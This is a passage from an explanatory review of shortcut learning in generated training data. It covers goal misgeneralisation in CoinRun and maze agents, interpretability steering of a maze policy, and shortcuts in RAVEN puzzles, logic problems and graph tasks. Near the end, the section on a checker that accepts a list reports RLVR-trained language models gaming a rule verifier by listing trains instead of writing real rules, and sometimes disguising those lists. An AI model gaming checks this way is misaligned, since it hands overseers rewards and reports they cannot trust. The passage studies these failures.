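Among the networks trained without any loops, IT-Net did best on mazes with loops. More than one rule therefore fits loop-free data, and the network's design or training method influenced which one it learned. Knutson and colleagues wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. DT-Net's failures at the start cell make that doubtful, since plain dead-end filling also fits the data and has no such weakness.

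### Is this goal misgeneralisation?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation may cause the failures on mazes with loops. In support of this, DT-Net still removes dead ends competently when doing so no longer gives the right answer. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation is also broad enough to include supervised networks.

DT-Net is a supervised solver that applies a rule that works only on trees, and saying that it has the goal of removing dead ends adds nothing to that description. The post on dead-end filling calls the rule "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two cells. However, those cells come from the input picture, so they are not a goal that the network carries from one maze to the next. The evidence supports the claim that DT-Net uses regularities of its training mazes, but not that it pursues one as a goal.

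The failures at the start cell fit the label even less well, because the wrong answers don't seem to serve any consistent alternative goal.

DT-Net may also fail Shah and colleagues' test of ability, because its training never required it to compare the lengths of two routes. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch instead of tuning the original on mazes with loops, so it is unclear whether a little tuning would have been enough.

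## When does a policy pursue the regularity instead of the reward?

Agents have learned to pursue a regularity instead of the reward when their training levels rarely separated the two. In one game, separating them in 2% of levels was enough for most agents to seek the reward, while in another it took about 10%. In all these experiments, the regularity concerned objects in the level, such as a coin's position or colour. None of the studies tested whether an agent can learn to pursue a feature of the walls, such as dead ends.

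The evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents, which can head for the wrong place, unlike the maze solvers in the last two sections.

### CoinRun agents go right

The agent in CoinRun starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. By default, the generator always puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents from the first section's example on 100,000 such levels. When the coin was instead placed at a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

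An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the coin less often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using another training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

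Langosco and colleagues made the wall beside the coin passable to test whether the agents were heading for the wall or just going right. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through.

Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no significant difference to it across 950 images. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to give the wall a high value, although the reward depended only on the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

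### Keys instead of chests

In CoinRun, the regularity and the reward went together perfectly during training, but they don't have to. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which opening a chest uses up one key and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys appeared more often than rewards.

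Episode length can produce a similar regularity. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Only apples earned a reward, but shields protected the agent from the monsters. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were nearly always worth having. When these agents played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps saw enough of the monster-free part of the game to avoid this.

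### How many exceptions does training need?

Langosco and colleagues next placed the coin at random in a share of CoinRun's training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares made them more likely still.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short distance in most levels instead of a long distance in a few. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

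Mazes can require more exceptions, meaning levels that separate the regularity from the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of these levels from 0.001% to 10%. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, which can be anywhere in the maze. The third is a version of keys and chests. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce agents that sought the reward.

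| Game | Regularity | Change to the training levels | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin placed at random in 2% | Langosco and colleagues |
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of every level | Shah and colleagues |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere in about 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
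| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart in about 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and chests | Few keys, many chests | Many keys, few chests in about 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

The 2% for CoinRun may not be a threshold, because Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero. The corner and the dish probably differ because the corner is in the same place in every maze, which makes it easier to learn than the cheese. The dish lacks this advantage because an agent has to find it afresh each time, as it does the cheese. But these are different games, and nobody has isolated the cause, so a developer can't assume that a share that worked in one game will work in another. Other training methods, covered in a later section, need fewer exceptions.

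The change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking is gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. As the share of exceptions in training rose, the agents reached the cheese in more of these positions.

Langosco and colleagues found the same gradual change when they enlarged the region where the cheese could be. They used the maze game from Procgen, a collection of sixteen generated games introduced by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm and normally puts the cheese anywhere in the maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese at varying positions in a square region around the corner did better, but they still relied on location until the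 region was quite large.

### Colour or shape?

A regularity can also lie in what the reward looks like. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

This result is weaker than it looks. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) points out that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. The line disappeared completely in about half the levels, and the gem in a fifth. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible.

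They built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes and clearly visible objects. They also changed the maze generator to avoid dead ends, because otherwise one object could block the only route to the other. These mazes must contain loops, since every spanning tree has at least two dead ends. They made this change for convenience, and it can't show whether dead ends matter to an agent, because neither the training nor the test mazes had any.

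Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

A computer stores each pixel's colour as a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red values or the green ones, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If it uses the green values, a green line and a yellow gem look equally bright, and only the line has the right shape. If it uses the red values, the gem is visible but the green line barely is. So an agent may seem to pursue shape merely because it happened to learn from the green values.

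To check this, the researchers made the background black, trained another 100 agents and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. Agents trained to find a red line on black have only one channel to learn from, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which remains unexplained.

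Agents trained with different seeds can behave differently, so a single agent is poor evidence of what a training set-up produces. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably not see that behaviour.

In 2026, Brown and Young found the opposite preference in their mazes, where agents' choices generally depended more on an object's shape than its colour. Object size may explain part of the difference. Each cell in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels wide, while an object in the original Procgen experiment could shrink to one or two pixels, too few to show a shape. Size can't explain all of it, though, because shapes were clearly visible to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents too.

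Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training. It gives each feature a weight, and the value of an object is the sum of the weights of its features. Let $\phi$ list the features of the training goal and $\phi'$ those of another object, and let the matrix $S$ describe how readily the network learns each feature. If all weights start at zero and training runs to completion, the other object's value relative to the goal's is

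$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi)}=\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}.$$

For example, suppose the goal is a red cross, $S$ has no entries linking different features, and its entry for the cross shape is twice its entry for red. Then a blue cross gets $2^2/(2^2+1^2)=4/5$ of the goal's value and a red ring gets 1/5. Training on the red cross made the blue cross valuable even though the agent never received a reward for it.

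Goals can also outlast the training that produced them. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's other features. So if a developer corrects a faulty generator halfway through training, the agents might keep pursuing the old regularity. The effect of order seems modest, however, because a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted preferences almost as well.

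### Inside a policy that sometimes goes to the corner

How an agent comes to choose the corner over the cheese can't be learned from its behaviour alone. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

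They ran the agent in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the route to it split off from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so it pursues the cheese more often than the corner, unlike the agents trained with the cheese always in the corner. Five squares are 20% of the width and height of the largest mazes. A similar range was enough to make Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents seek coins everywhere, but the maze agent kept a clear bias toward the old location.

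Distance helps explain whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. The researchers fitted a model with three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the point where the routes split to the cheese. The model correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases. Always guessing "cheese" is right in 71.4%, so the model makes over a third fewer errors.

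Straight-line distance to the cheese affected whether the agent pursued it, even after controlling for walking distance. These mazes have no loops, so only walking distance determines how soon the agent can collect its reward. An agent that planned purely to get the cheese would have no use for straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it.

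#### Changing the agent's course

About halfway through the network, each picture becomes 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Eleven of these had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the agent used them, the researchers replaced their values with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position, with a small effect from something else.

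Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent in many mazes by raising just one of the 32,768 values in this part of the network. The agent often walked to the place in the maze that corresponded to that value and ignored the cheese. It was hard to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the top right.

To measure this control, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways to track the cheese. The control was far from complete, since an agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.65 has only about a 1% chance of walking ten steps without a mistake.

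They could also change the agent's course by adding or subtracting whole patterns. Let $a$ be the network's values at this stage. The pattern for cheese is the difference between the values with and without cheese in the same maze, and the altered values are

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(a_{\text{cheese}}-a_{\text{no cheese}}).$$

Subtracting the pattern ($\alpha=-1$) made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it ($\alpha=+1$) had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the top right corner drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. The network evidently doesn't store its destination as a single quantity that researchers can increase or decrease.

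The internal evidence is stronger for the cheese than for the corner. All eleven channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal, and Mini and colleagues report none that track the corner. They made the corner pattern by comparing two mazes whose walls differed near the top right, so the pattern may partly represent the walls rather than a destination.

Other findings from inside such networks are even weaker evidence about goals. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), simple classifiers detected cheese at one particular position from a maze network's internal values with about 99% accuracy. But they did equally well on the output of the network's first layer, which has barely processed the picture. The network contains the information, but this doesn't show that the agent acts on it.

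### Goal or habit?

These agents may have learned habits rather than goals. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes habits as shortcuts that work only along the routes an agent usually takes.

In *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and has to reach the goal of that colour at the other end. It learns to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. It can then forget the signal, because its location shows which goal to choose. When *Bad Habits* adds a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other, its average return falls because it still chooses by location. The agent's own routine created the link between location and goal, whereas in CoinRun the regularity came from the level generator.

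The usual reply is that the agents in generated levels stay competent in places they have never seen. In the T-maze the walls never change, so a table with one move for each location is enough. Such a table would fail in the Procgen mazes because every level has different walls. The Procgen agents also have no memory, so they must choose each move from the current picture. To reach the top right corner of a new maze, an agent has to go left or down wherever the route does. "Goal" is a useful description of the corner because the agent reaches it by different moves in different mazes.

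The reply works less well for CoinRun. An agent could finish a level by following the rule "go right and jump over whatever is in the way", which doesn't specify a destination. The agent's behaviour at the passable wall fits that rule. Langosco and colleagues call moving right a directional proxy and the corner a location proxy. The word "goal" suits the corner better.

#### Can a test settle it?

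Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, described in the first section, depends on whether an agent with some objective explains a trajectory better than a device with a fixed rule. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that trajectories heading for where the goal used to be came from an agent, and a probability of 0.07 for trajectories that mostly wandered at random.

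The researchers wrote these trajectories to imitate different kinds of failure, so the results don't show how the test would classify a trained network. Each device could react only to the type of square directly in front of it, so none could use a table of locations and moves like the one that suffices in the T-maze. The test can tell purposeful movement from wandering, but it might classify a habit based on location as a goal. No test of behaviour on a single fixed maze could avoid this, because an agent that always walks to one corner makes the same moves as a table that leads there, but changing the walls would distinguish them.

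The definition requires the agent to earn a low reward in the new environment but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, doesn't specify what counts as low. For example, Mini and colleagues' agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the difficult mazes, and it is unclear whether that is low enough to meet the definition.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The agent-or-device test is consistent with much of this criticism. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the test rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the view that we can say only how well the language of beliefs and desires describes a system, and that there is no further fact about whether the system really has goals.

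Claims about what these agents pursue can still be tested. "It is heading for the wall" was a reasonable description of the CoinRun agent until the test with a passable wall showed that it was wrong. "It is heading for the corner" lets us predict which way an agent will turn in a new maze. These predictions don't depend on whether the agent also has a goal in some deeper sense.

Experimenters still need to measure competence separately, since an agent may miss the cheese because it can't find the way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that compares an agent's performance with the best that its abilities allow, where 1 means full use of those abilities and 0 means random performance. An experimenter could apply the same idea to mazes by measuring how well an agent finds its way when the cheese is in the usual corner, then moving the cheese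 and scoring how directly the agent heads for the cheese and for the corner. A high score for the corner and a low one for the cheese would be good evidence of a misplaced goal.

### Could dead ends become a goal?

All the regularities so far concern where the generator puts objects in a level, what they look like and how many there are. The maze algorithms instead leave regularities in the pattern of corridors, junctions and dead ends. None of these studies made such a pattern predict the reward and then checked whether agents pursued it.

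These experiments also don't show how often misplaced goals arise without a researcher's intervention. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the effect. Langosco and colleagues had to move the cheese to the corner, because the original game places it at random. CoinRun is the exception, since its generator puts the coin at the far right by default.

A generator could easily tie the reward to dead ends by accident. If it places the goal as far as possible from the start of a perfect maze, the goal will always be in a dead end, because any other cell has a neighbor one step farther from the start. An agent trained on these mazes might learn to head for distant dead ends instead of the goal object.

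A direct test would have to make dead ends a reliable guide to the reward. Putting the cheese in a random dead end of an ordinary maze wouldn't be enough, because a 15-by-15 maze made with Kruskal's algorithm has about 68 dead ends. An agent that went to any dead end would usually find nothing, so training would discourage that behavior.

The experimenter could instead start with mazes that have no dead ends, like those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and turn one random cell into a dead end by closing all but one of its openings. The rest of the maze must stay connected, and no other cell may become a dead end. In training, the cheese is always in that cell. In the test, the cheese is in an ordinary cell and the dead end is empty. The cheese and the dead end should be equally far from the start, and neither should be on the way to the other.

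A second group of agents would train on the same mazes with the cheese in random cells. This group would show how often an agent enters the dead end by accident, much as the invisible coin did in CoinRun. Each group should contain many agents trained with different seeds, since one agent may be unusual.

If the first group walked straight to the empty dead end much more often than the second, the agents would be pursuing a feature of the walls. If the agents instead headed for the cheese but got lost more often when it wasn't in a dead end, they would be using the wall pattern to find their way without having made it their goal.

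The result is hard to predict. Cheese is a distinctive patch of colour, and the agents may learn to look for it and ignore the walls. But a dead end is a small pattern of three walls around a cell, which a convolutional network should detect easily. If the agents always chose the cheese, the experimenter could make it fainter and see whether they started choosing the dead end.

Long corridors need a slightly different design. The cheese could lie at the end of the longest corridor in training and at the end of a short one in the test. The experimenter would have to keep the walking distance from the start to the cheese the same in both, to rule out the possibility that the agents had only learned to go far from the start. Corridors also stretch across more of the picture than dead ends, so they may be harder for a network to learn.

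An easier first step would be to reanalyse the 5,239 mazes from Mini and colleagues' study. Their model for predicting the agent's choice used only positions and distances. Adding the number of junctions and dead ends along each route would show whether wall patterns help predict that choice. Any link would be only a correlation, but it would suggest which patterns to vary in an experiment.

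## Do generated puzzles, logic problems and graphs have the same weakness?

Yes, models trained on generated visual puzzles, logic problems and graphs have scored well by relying on regularities in the data instead of the intended method. Language models trained by RLVR have also exploited a different flaw, in the program that checks their answers.

| Task | Where the flaw lies | What a model can do instead of the task |
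|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (RAVEN) | Answer options | Pick the option that has most in common with the others |
| Logic problems | Instances | Guess from the number of facts and rules |
| Finding a route through a graph | Instances | Look only one or two steps ahead |
| Deciding whether two points are connected | Instances | Check whether both have many links |
| Finding a rule that fits some examples | Checker | List the examples |

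### Answering without the question

RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 generated puzzles from 2019, imitates a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver must work out how the pictures are related and choose the missing one from eight options. The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape, size or colour. This keeps the wrong options plausible, but it also lets a solver identify the right one from the options alone.

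Here are eight toy options made in the same way.

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | large | blue |
| 2 | pentagon | small | blue |
| 3 | pentagon | large | red |
| 4 | pentagon | large | green |
| 5 | circle | large | blue |
| 6 | pentagon | large | blue |
| 7 | pentagon | medium | blue |
| 8 | pentagon | large | yellow |

Six options are pentagons, six are large and five are blue. Option 6 has all three features, so it must be the answer regardless of the question.

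This vote almost always works. If $m$ of the seven wrong options differ from the right one in colour, the right colour appears $8-m$ times. Each wrong colour appears only once, because two options with the same single change would be identical. So the right colour wins the vote unless $m = 7$, and the same is true of the other attributes.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks that were given only the answer options. Guessing would give 12.5%. A standard image network reached about 72%, and CoPINet, a network designed to compare the options, reached about 94%. CoPINet scored about 91% when it was also given the question, so the question did not help.

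Hu and colleagues then built I-RAVEN, which keeps the questions but replaces the answer options. The new generator starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed. It copies both of these with a second attribute changed, then copies all four with a third changed. In the simplest case, the result is every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Each value appears four times, so a vote for the most common value is always tied. The accuracy of the networks that saw only the options fell to about 12% and 14%.

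CoPINet scored about 46% on I-RAVEN with the question visible. A network that worked out the missing picture should score at least as well on I-RAVEN as on RAVEN, because I-RAVEN's wrong options differ from the right one by at least as much as RAVEN's do. Much of CoPINet's 91% on RAVEN must therefore have come from the options, so the benchmark greatly overstated what the network had learned. Later networks have solved over 90% of puzzles with balanced options.

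A difference between right and wrong options doesn't always matter this much. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) found a faint difference in GooseReason, a collection of training questions for language models, but no sign that a small model learned to exploit it.

### Logic problems from two samplers

In RAVEN, one design decision caused the problem. Logic problems are harder to fix because many of their clues come from logic itself.

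*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses generated problems, each with a list of facts, a list of rules and a query. For example, the fact might be that Alice is kind, and the rules might be that kind people are brave and that people who are brave and calm are proud. The query "Alice is brave" is then true, while "Alice is proud" counts as false because nothing proves that she is calm.

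Zhang and colleagues generated logic problems with two samplers. One picks the facts and rules at random and then works out which statements are true. The other first decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that agree. Both can produce every problem of the permitted size. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on several hundred thousand problems from each sampler. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs.

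| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each model does well on the problems that the other fails, so difficulty can't explain these drops, though it might explain the drop for DFS mazes. Zhang and colleagues also showed that BERT is large enough for the task by manually setting its parameters so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

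Training on both samplers didn't solve the problem either. The resulting model scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% when a small change to the truth-first sampler gave statements more alternative proofs.

#### Clues that come from logic

The number of rules in a problem is one clue to whether a statement is true. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but can never make it unprovable, so statements tend to be true more often in problems with more rules. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of the queries were true. Any ordinary sampler will produce some link of this kind, but its strength and shape vary between samplers, so a model that learns the link from one sampler will misjudge problems from another.

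To test whether BERT used this clue, Zhang and colleagues removed problems until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. On six-step problems, the model trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original test and 88.3% on the balanced one. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But a model trained on the balanced data also dropped, from 97.0% to 94.4%, so the balanced problems seem to be slightly harder in some other way. Reliance on the number of rules would then explain four or five points of the first model's seven-point drop.

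Balancing the training data raised accuracy on six-step truth-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The number of rules is therefore one of several clues, and removing them all is expensive. Suppose that a share $p$ of the problems in some group have the answer "true". To balance the group, the developer keeps all the problems with the rarer answer and an equal number of the others, which is a share $2\min(p,1-p)$ of the group. If the groups are to keep their relative sizes, every other group must shrink by at least as much. The generator must therefore make at least

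$$k=\frac{1}{2\min(p,\,1-p)}$$

times as many problems as the developer needs. Combining clues pushes $p$ closer to 1:

| Group of problems | Queries that are true | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also a certain average rule length | 97.5% | 20 times |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are minimum figures, since other groups may be even less balanced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues at once is infeasible. Their calculation assumes that the developer discards unwanted problems. A generator that builds balanced problems directly, as I-RAVEN's does with its options, avoids this waste, but it can only balance clues that its designer has thought of.

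#### Writing out the steps

The gap between the samplers has since almost disappeared for models that write out their reasoning. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on rules-first problems and the steps leading to each answer. It scored 100% on new rules-first problems and 99.9% on truth-first ones. The same kind of model did much worse on both when it had to answer directly. The problems had at most 20 statements, compared with at most 30 in Zhang and colleagues' work.

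This is probably because the steps distinguish between two methods that can lead to the same final answer. A model that counts rules may often give the right answer, but it can't write a correct proof that way. This explanation is uncertain, because Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models also improved when they trained on traces from the wrong mazes, and György and colleagues did not try mismatched steps.

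Writing out the steps doesn't help with every regularity. Generators usually draw names from a fixed list, and models can fail on names that were never in the training data. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trace part of this failure to the vectors that a transformer uses to choose its next word. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the vectors for two unused names, they prove for a standard form of training that each step multiplies the distance between them by at most

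$$1-\eta\lambda+\eta r^2p.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\lambda$ is the strength of a common penalty on large parameters, $r$ limits the size of the network's internal output, and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives to either name. As the model learns never to predict these names, $p$ approaches zero and the factor drops below 1. The vectors then move closer together until the model can hardly tell the names apart. The model has lost an ability rather than learned a shortcut, since the names never predicted the answer.

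### Graphs that are too easy or too hard

Maze solving is a special case of finding a route through a graph, a set of points joined by links. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and asked them for the next point on a route to the goal.

They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search before it can tell which way to go. If the goal is two steps away, the model only has to find a neighbour of the start that links to the goal. A distant goal can also have a short lookahead if all the other branches end quickly, because the model can rule them out in a few steps.

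The obvious generator puts the points in order and links each one to a few random earlier points. Nearly all its graphs have a lookahead of one or two, and lookaheads above six almost never occur in graphs of 41 points. A model trained on 883 million examples from this generator still did badly at a lookahead of five, and more examples from the same generator would have helped little.

Saparov and colleagues then wrote a generator that produced every lookahead equally often. It built a chain of the chosen length from the start to the goal, and added other branches at least as long so that the model couldn't rule them out early. This left a new clue, because the start was the only point with no incoming link and every other point had exactly one. They removed it by adding extra points with random links and a chain that led into the start.

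A model trained on these graphs was almost perfect on graphs from all the generators tested. An analysis of its internal workings suggests that it actually searches. For each point, it tracks the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets to reach further. But learning to search became harder as the graphs grew, and neither larger models nor written search steps solved the problem.

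#### Counting links instead of following them

Too many hard graphs can also lead a model to the wrong rule. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected by a route. The training graphs had 20 points, and each pair was linked with probability 0.08, so a point had about 1.5 links on average. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind, but they got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every point links to every other point in its group.

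The models had partly learned to treat two points as connected if both had many links. This usually works in a random graph, where well-linked points tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails for two separate groups of ten points, where every point has nine links, all within its own group.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a limit on how far the model can search. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve every graph whose longest shortest route has at most $3^L$ links, but not every graph beyond that. For two layers, the limit is nine. If two points in a training graph are 12 links apart, the two-layer model can't trace the route, so it can reduce its error on that pair only by relying more on the number of links. Unconnected pairs have the opposite effect, because counting links leads the model to predict wrongly that they are connected. Which effect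 is stronger depends on the mix of training graphs.

They tested the explanation by removing every training graph beyond the limit. The same kind of two-layer transformer then generalised to the separate chains and did better on the separate groups. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but also removing the graphs at the limit made the models worse at longer routes.

Saparov and colleagues' models failed because hard graphs were too rare, while Ye and colleagues' models failed because too many graphs were too hard for them to solve. The results are compatible because a six-layer model is deep enough for the lookaheads of up to 20 in Saparov and colleagues' graphs. Both results suggest including graphs up to the hardest the model can solve, but few harder ones.

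Separate chains may also be hard in their own right. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers trained on such chains still struggled with new ones, though transformers learned grids almost perfectly. The failure on separate groups is therefore clearer evidence of link counting than the failure on chains.

Models don't always come to depend on an obvious regularity in their training data, such as a limit on problem length. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer had to find the end of a chain and received a reward only for the final answer. Every training problem needed at most four steps, but the model solved all the test problems, including some that needed up to 11, by following the chain one link at a time.

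### A checker that accepts a list

Some flaws are unrelated to how the generator samples instances. *SLR* (2025) describes a generator of rule-finding problems about trains. The model receives facts about each train, such as the colour of its cars, and whether it goes east or west. The model then has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

The checker tests only whether the rule and the facts together prove that every eastbound train goes east, without proving the same of any westbound train. A rule that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes this test on any problem, but it can't be used to predict which way a new train goes.

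Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. They gave each model 1,000 problems and counted the answers that passed the first check but failed the second.

| Model | Trained by RLVR? | Lists accepted by the first check | Hardest problems solved with a real rule |
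|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | Yes | 0 | 2% and 0% |
| Eight other models | No, or presumably not | 0 | 0–14% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is specific to models trained by RLVR. None of the other models wrote lists, even though they also failed most of the hardest problems, so failing isn't enough to make a model write one. But RLVR doesn't always lead to lists, since both Olmo 3 models wrote none. GPT-5 nano alone produced almost three-quarters of the lists. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so the table can't show why the GPT-5 models behave this way.

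A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train problems, one with the original checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two checkers' scores began to diverge after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The other copy showed almost no gap, so the original checker was responsible.

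In the mouse and cheese example, both policies earned the same reward, so training didn't favour either. Here the reward favours the wrong policy. When the model can't find a problem's rule, it gets full marks for a list and none for an honest but wrong rule. That would explain why lists were so much more common on hard problems. More varied trains would not help, because a list passes for any set of trains.

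Some lists were written as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. Their evidence is weak, because the original checker gives a plain list the same reward as a disguised one. The model may simply have been following the instruction to write a rule.

Arithmetic puzzles can have the same flaw. In a version of Countdown, where the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target, the model writes both its solution and the test that checks it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that a model trained by RLVR to pass its own test quickly learned to exploit the test. The reward then no longer tracks progress. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the average reward but lowers the share of correct answers.

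A checker can also be wrong because the generator stored a wrong answer. *Reasoning Core* found this problem in some tasks from SynLogic, another collection of generated puzzles.

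## What can an auditor find by examining the generator and its output?

An auditor can find many of a generator's regularities, and check whether any give away the answer, before anyone trains an agent on its output. The easiest check is to read the code. After that, the auditor can measure a sample of the output, train a small classifier to tell it apart from other generators' output, and test whether a model can predict the answer without seeing the part of the input that the task depends on.

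### Reading the code

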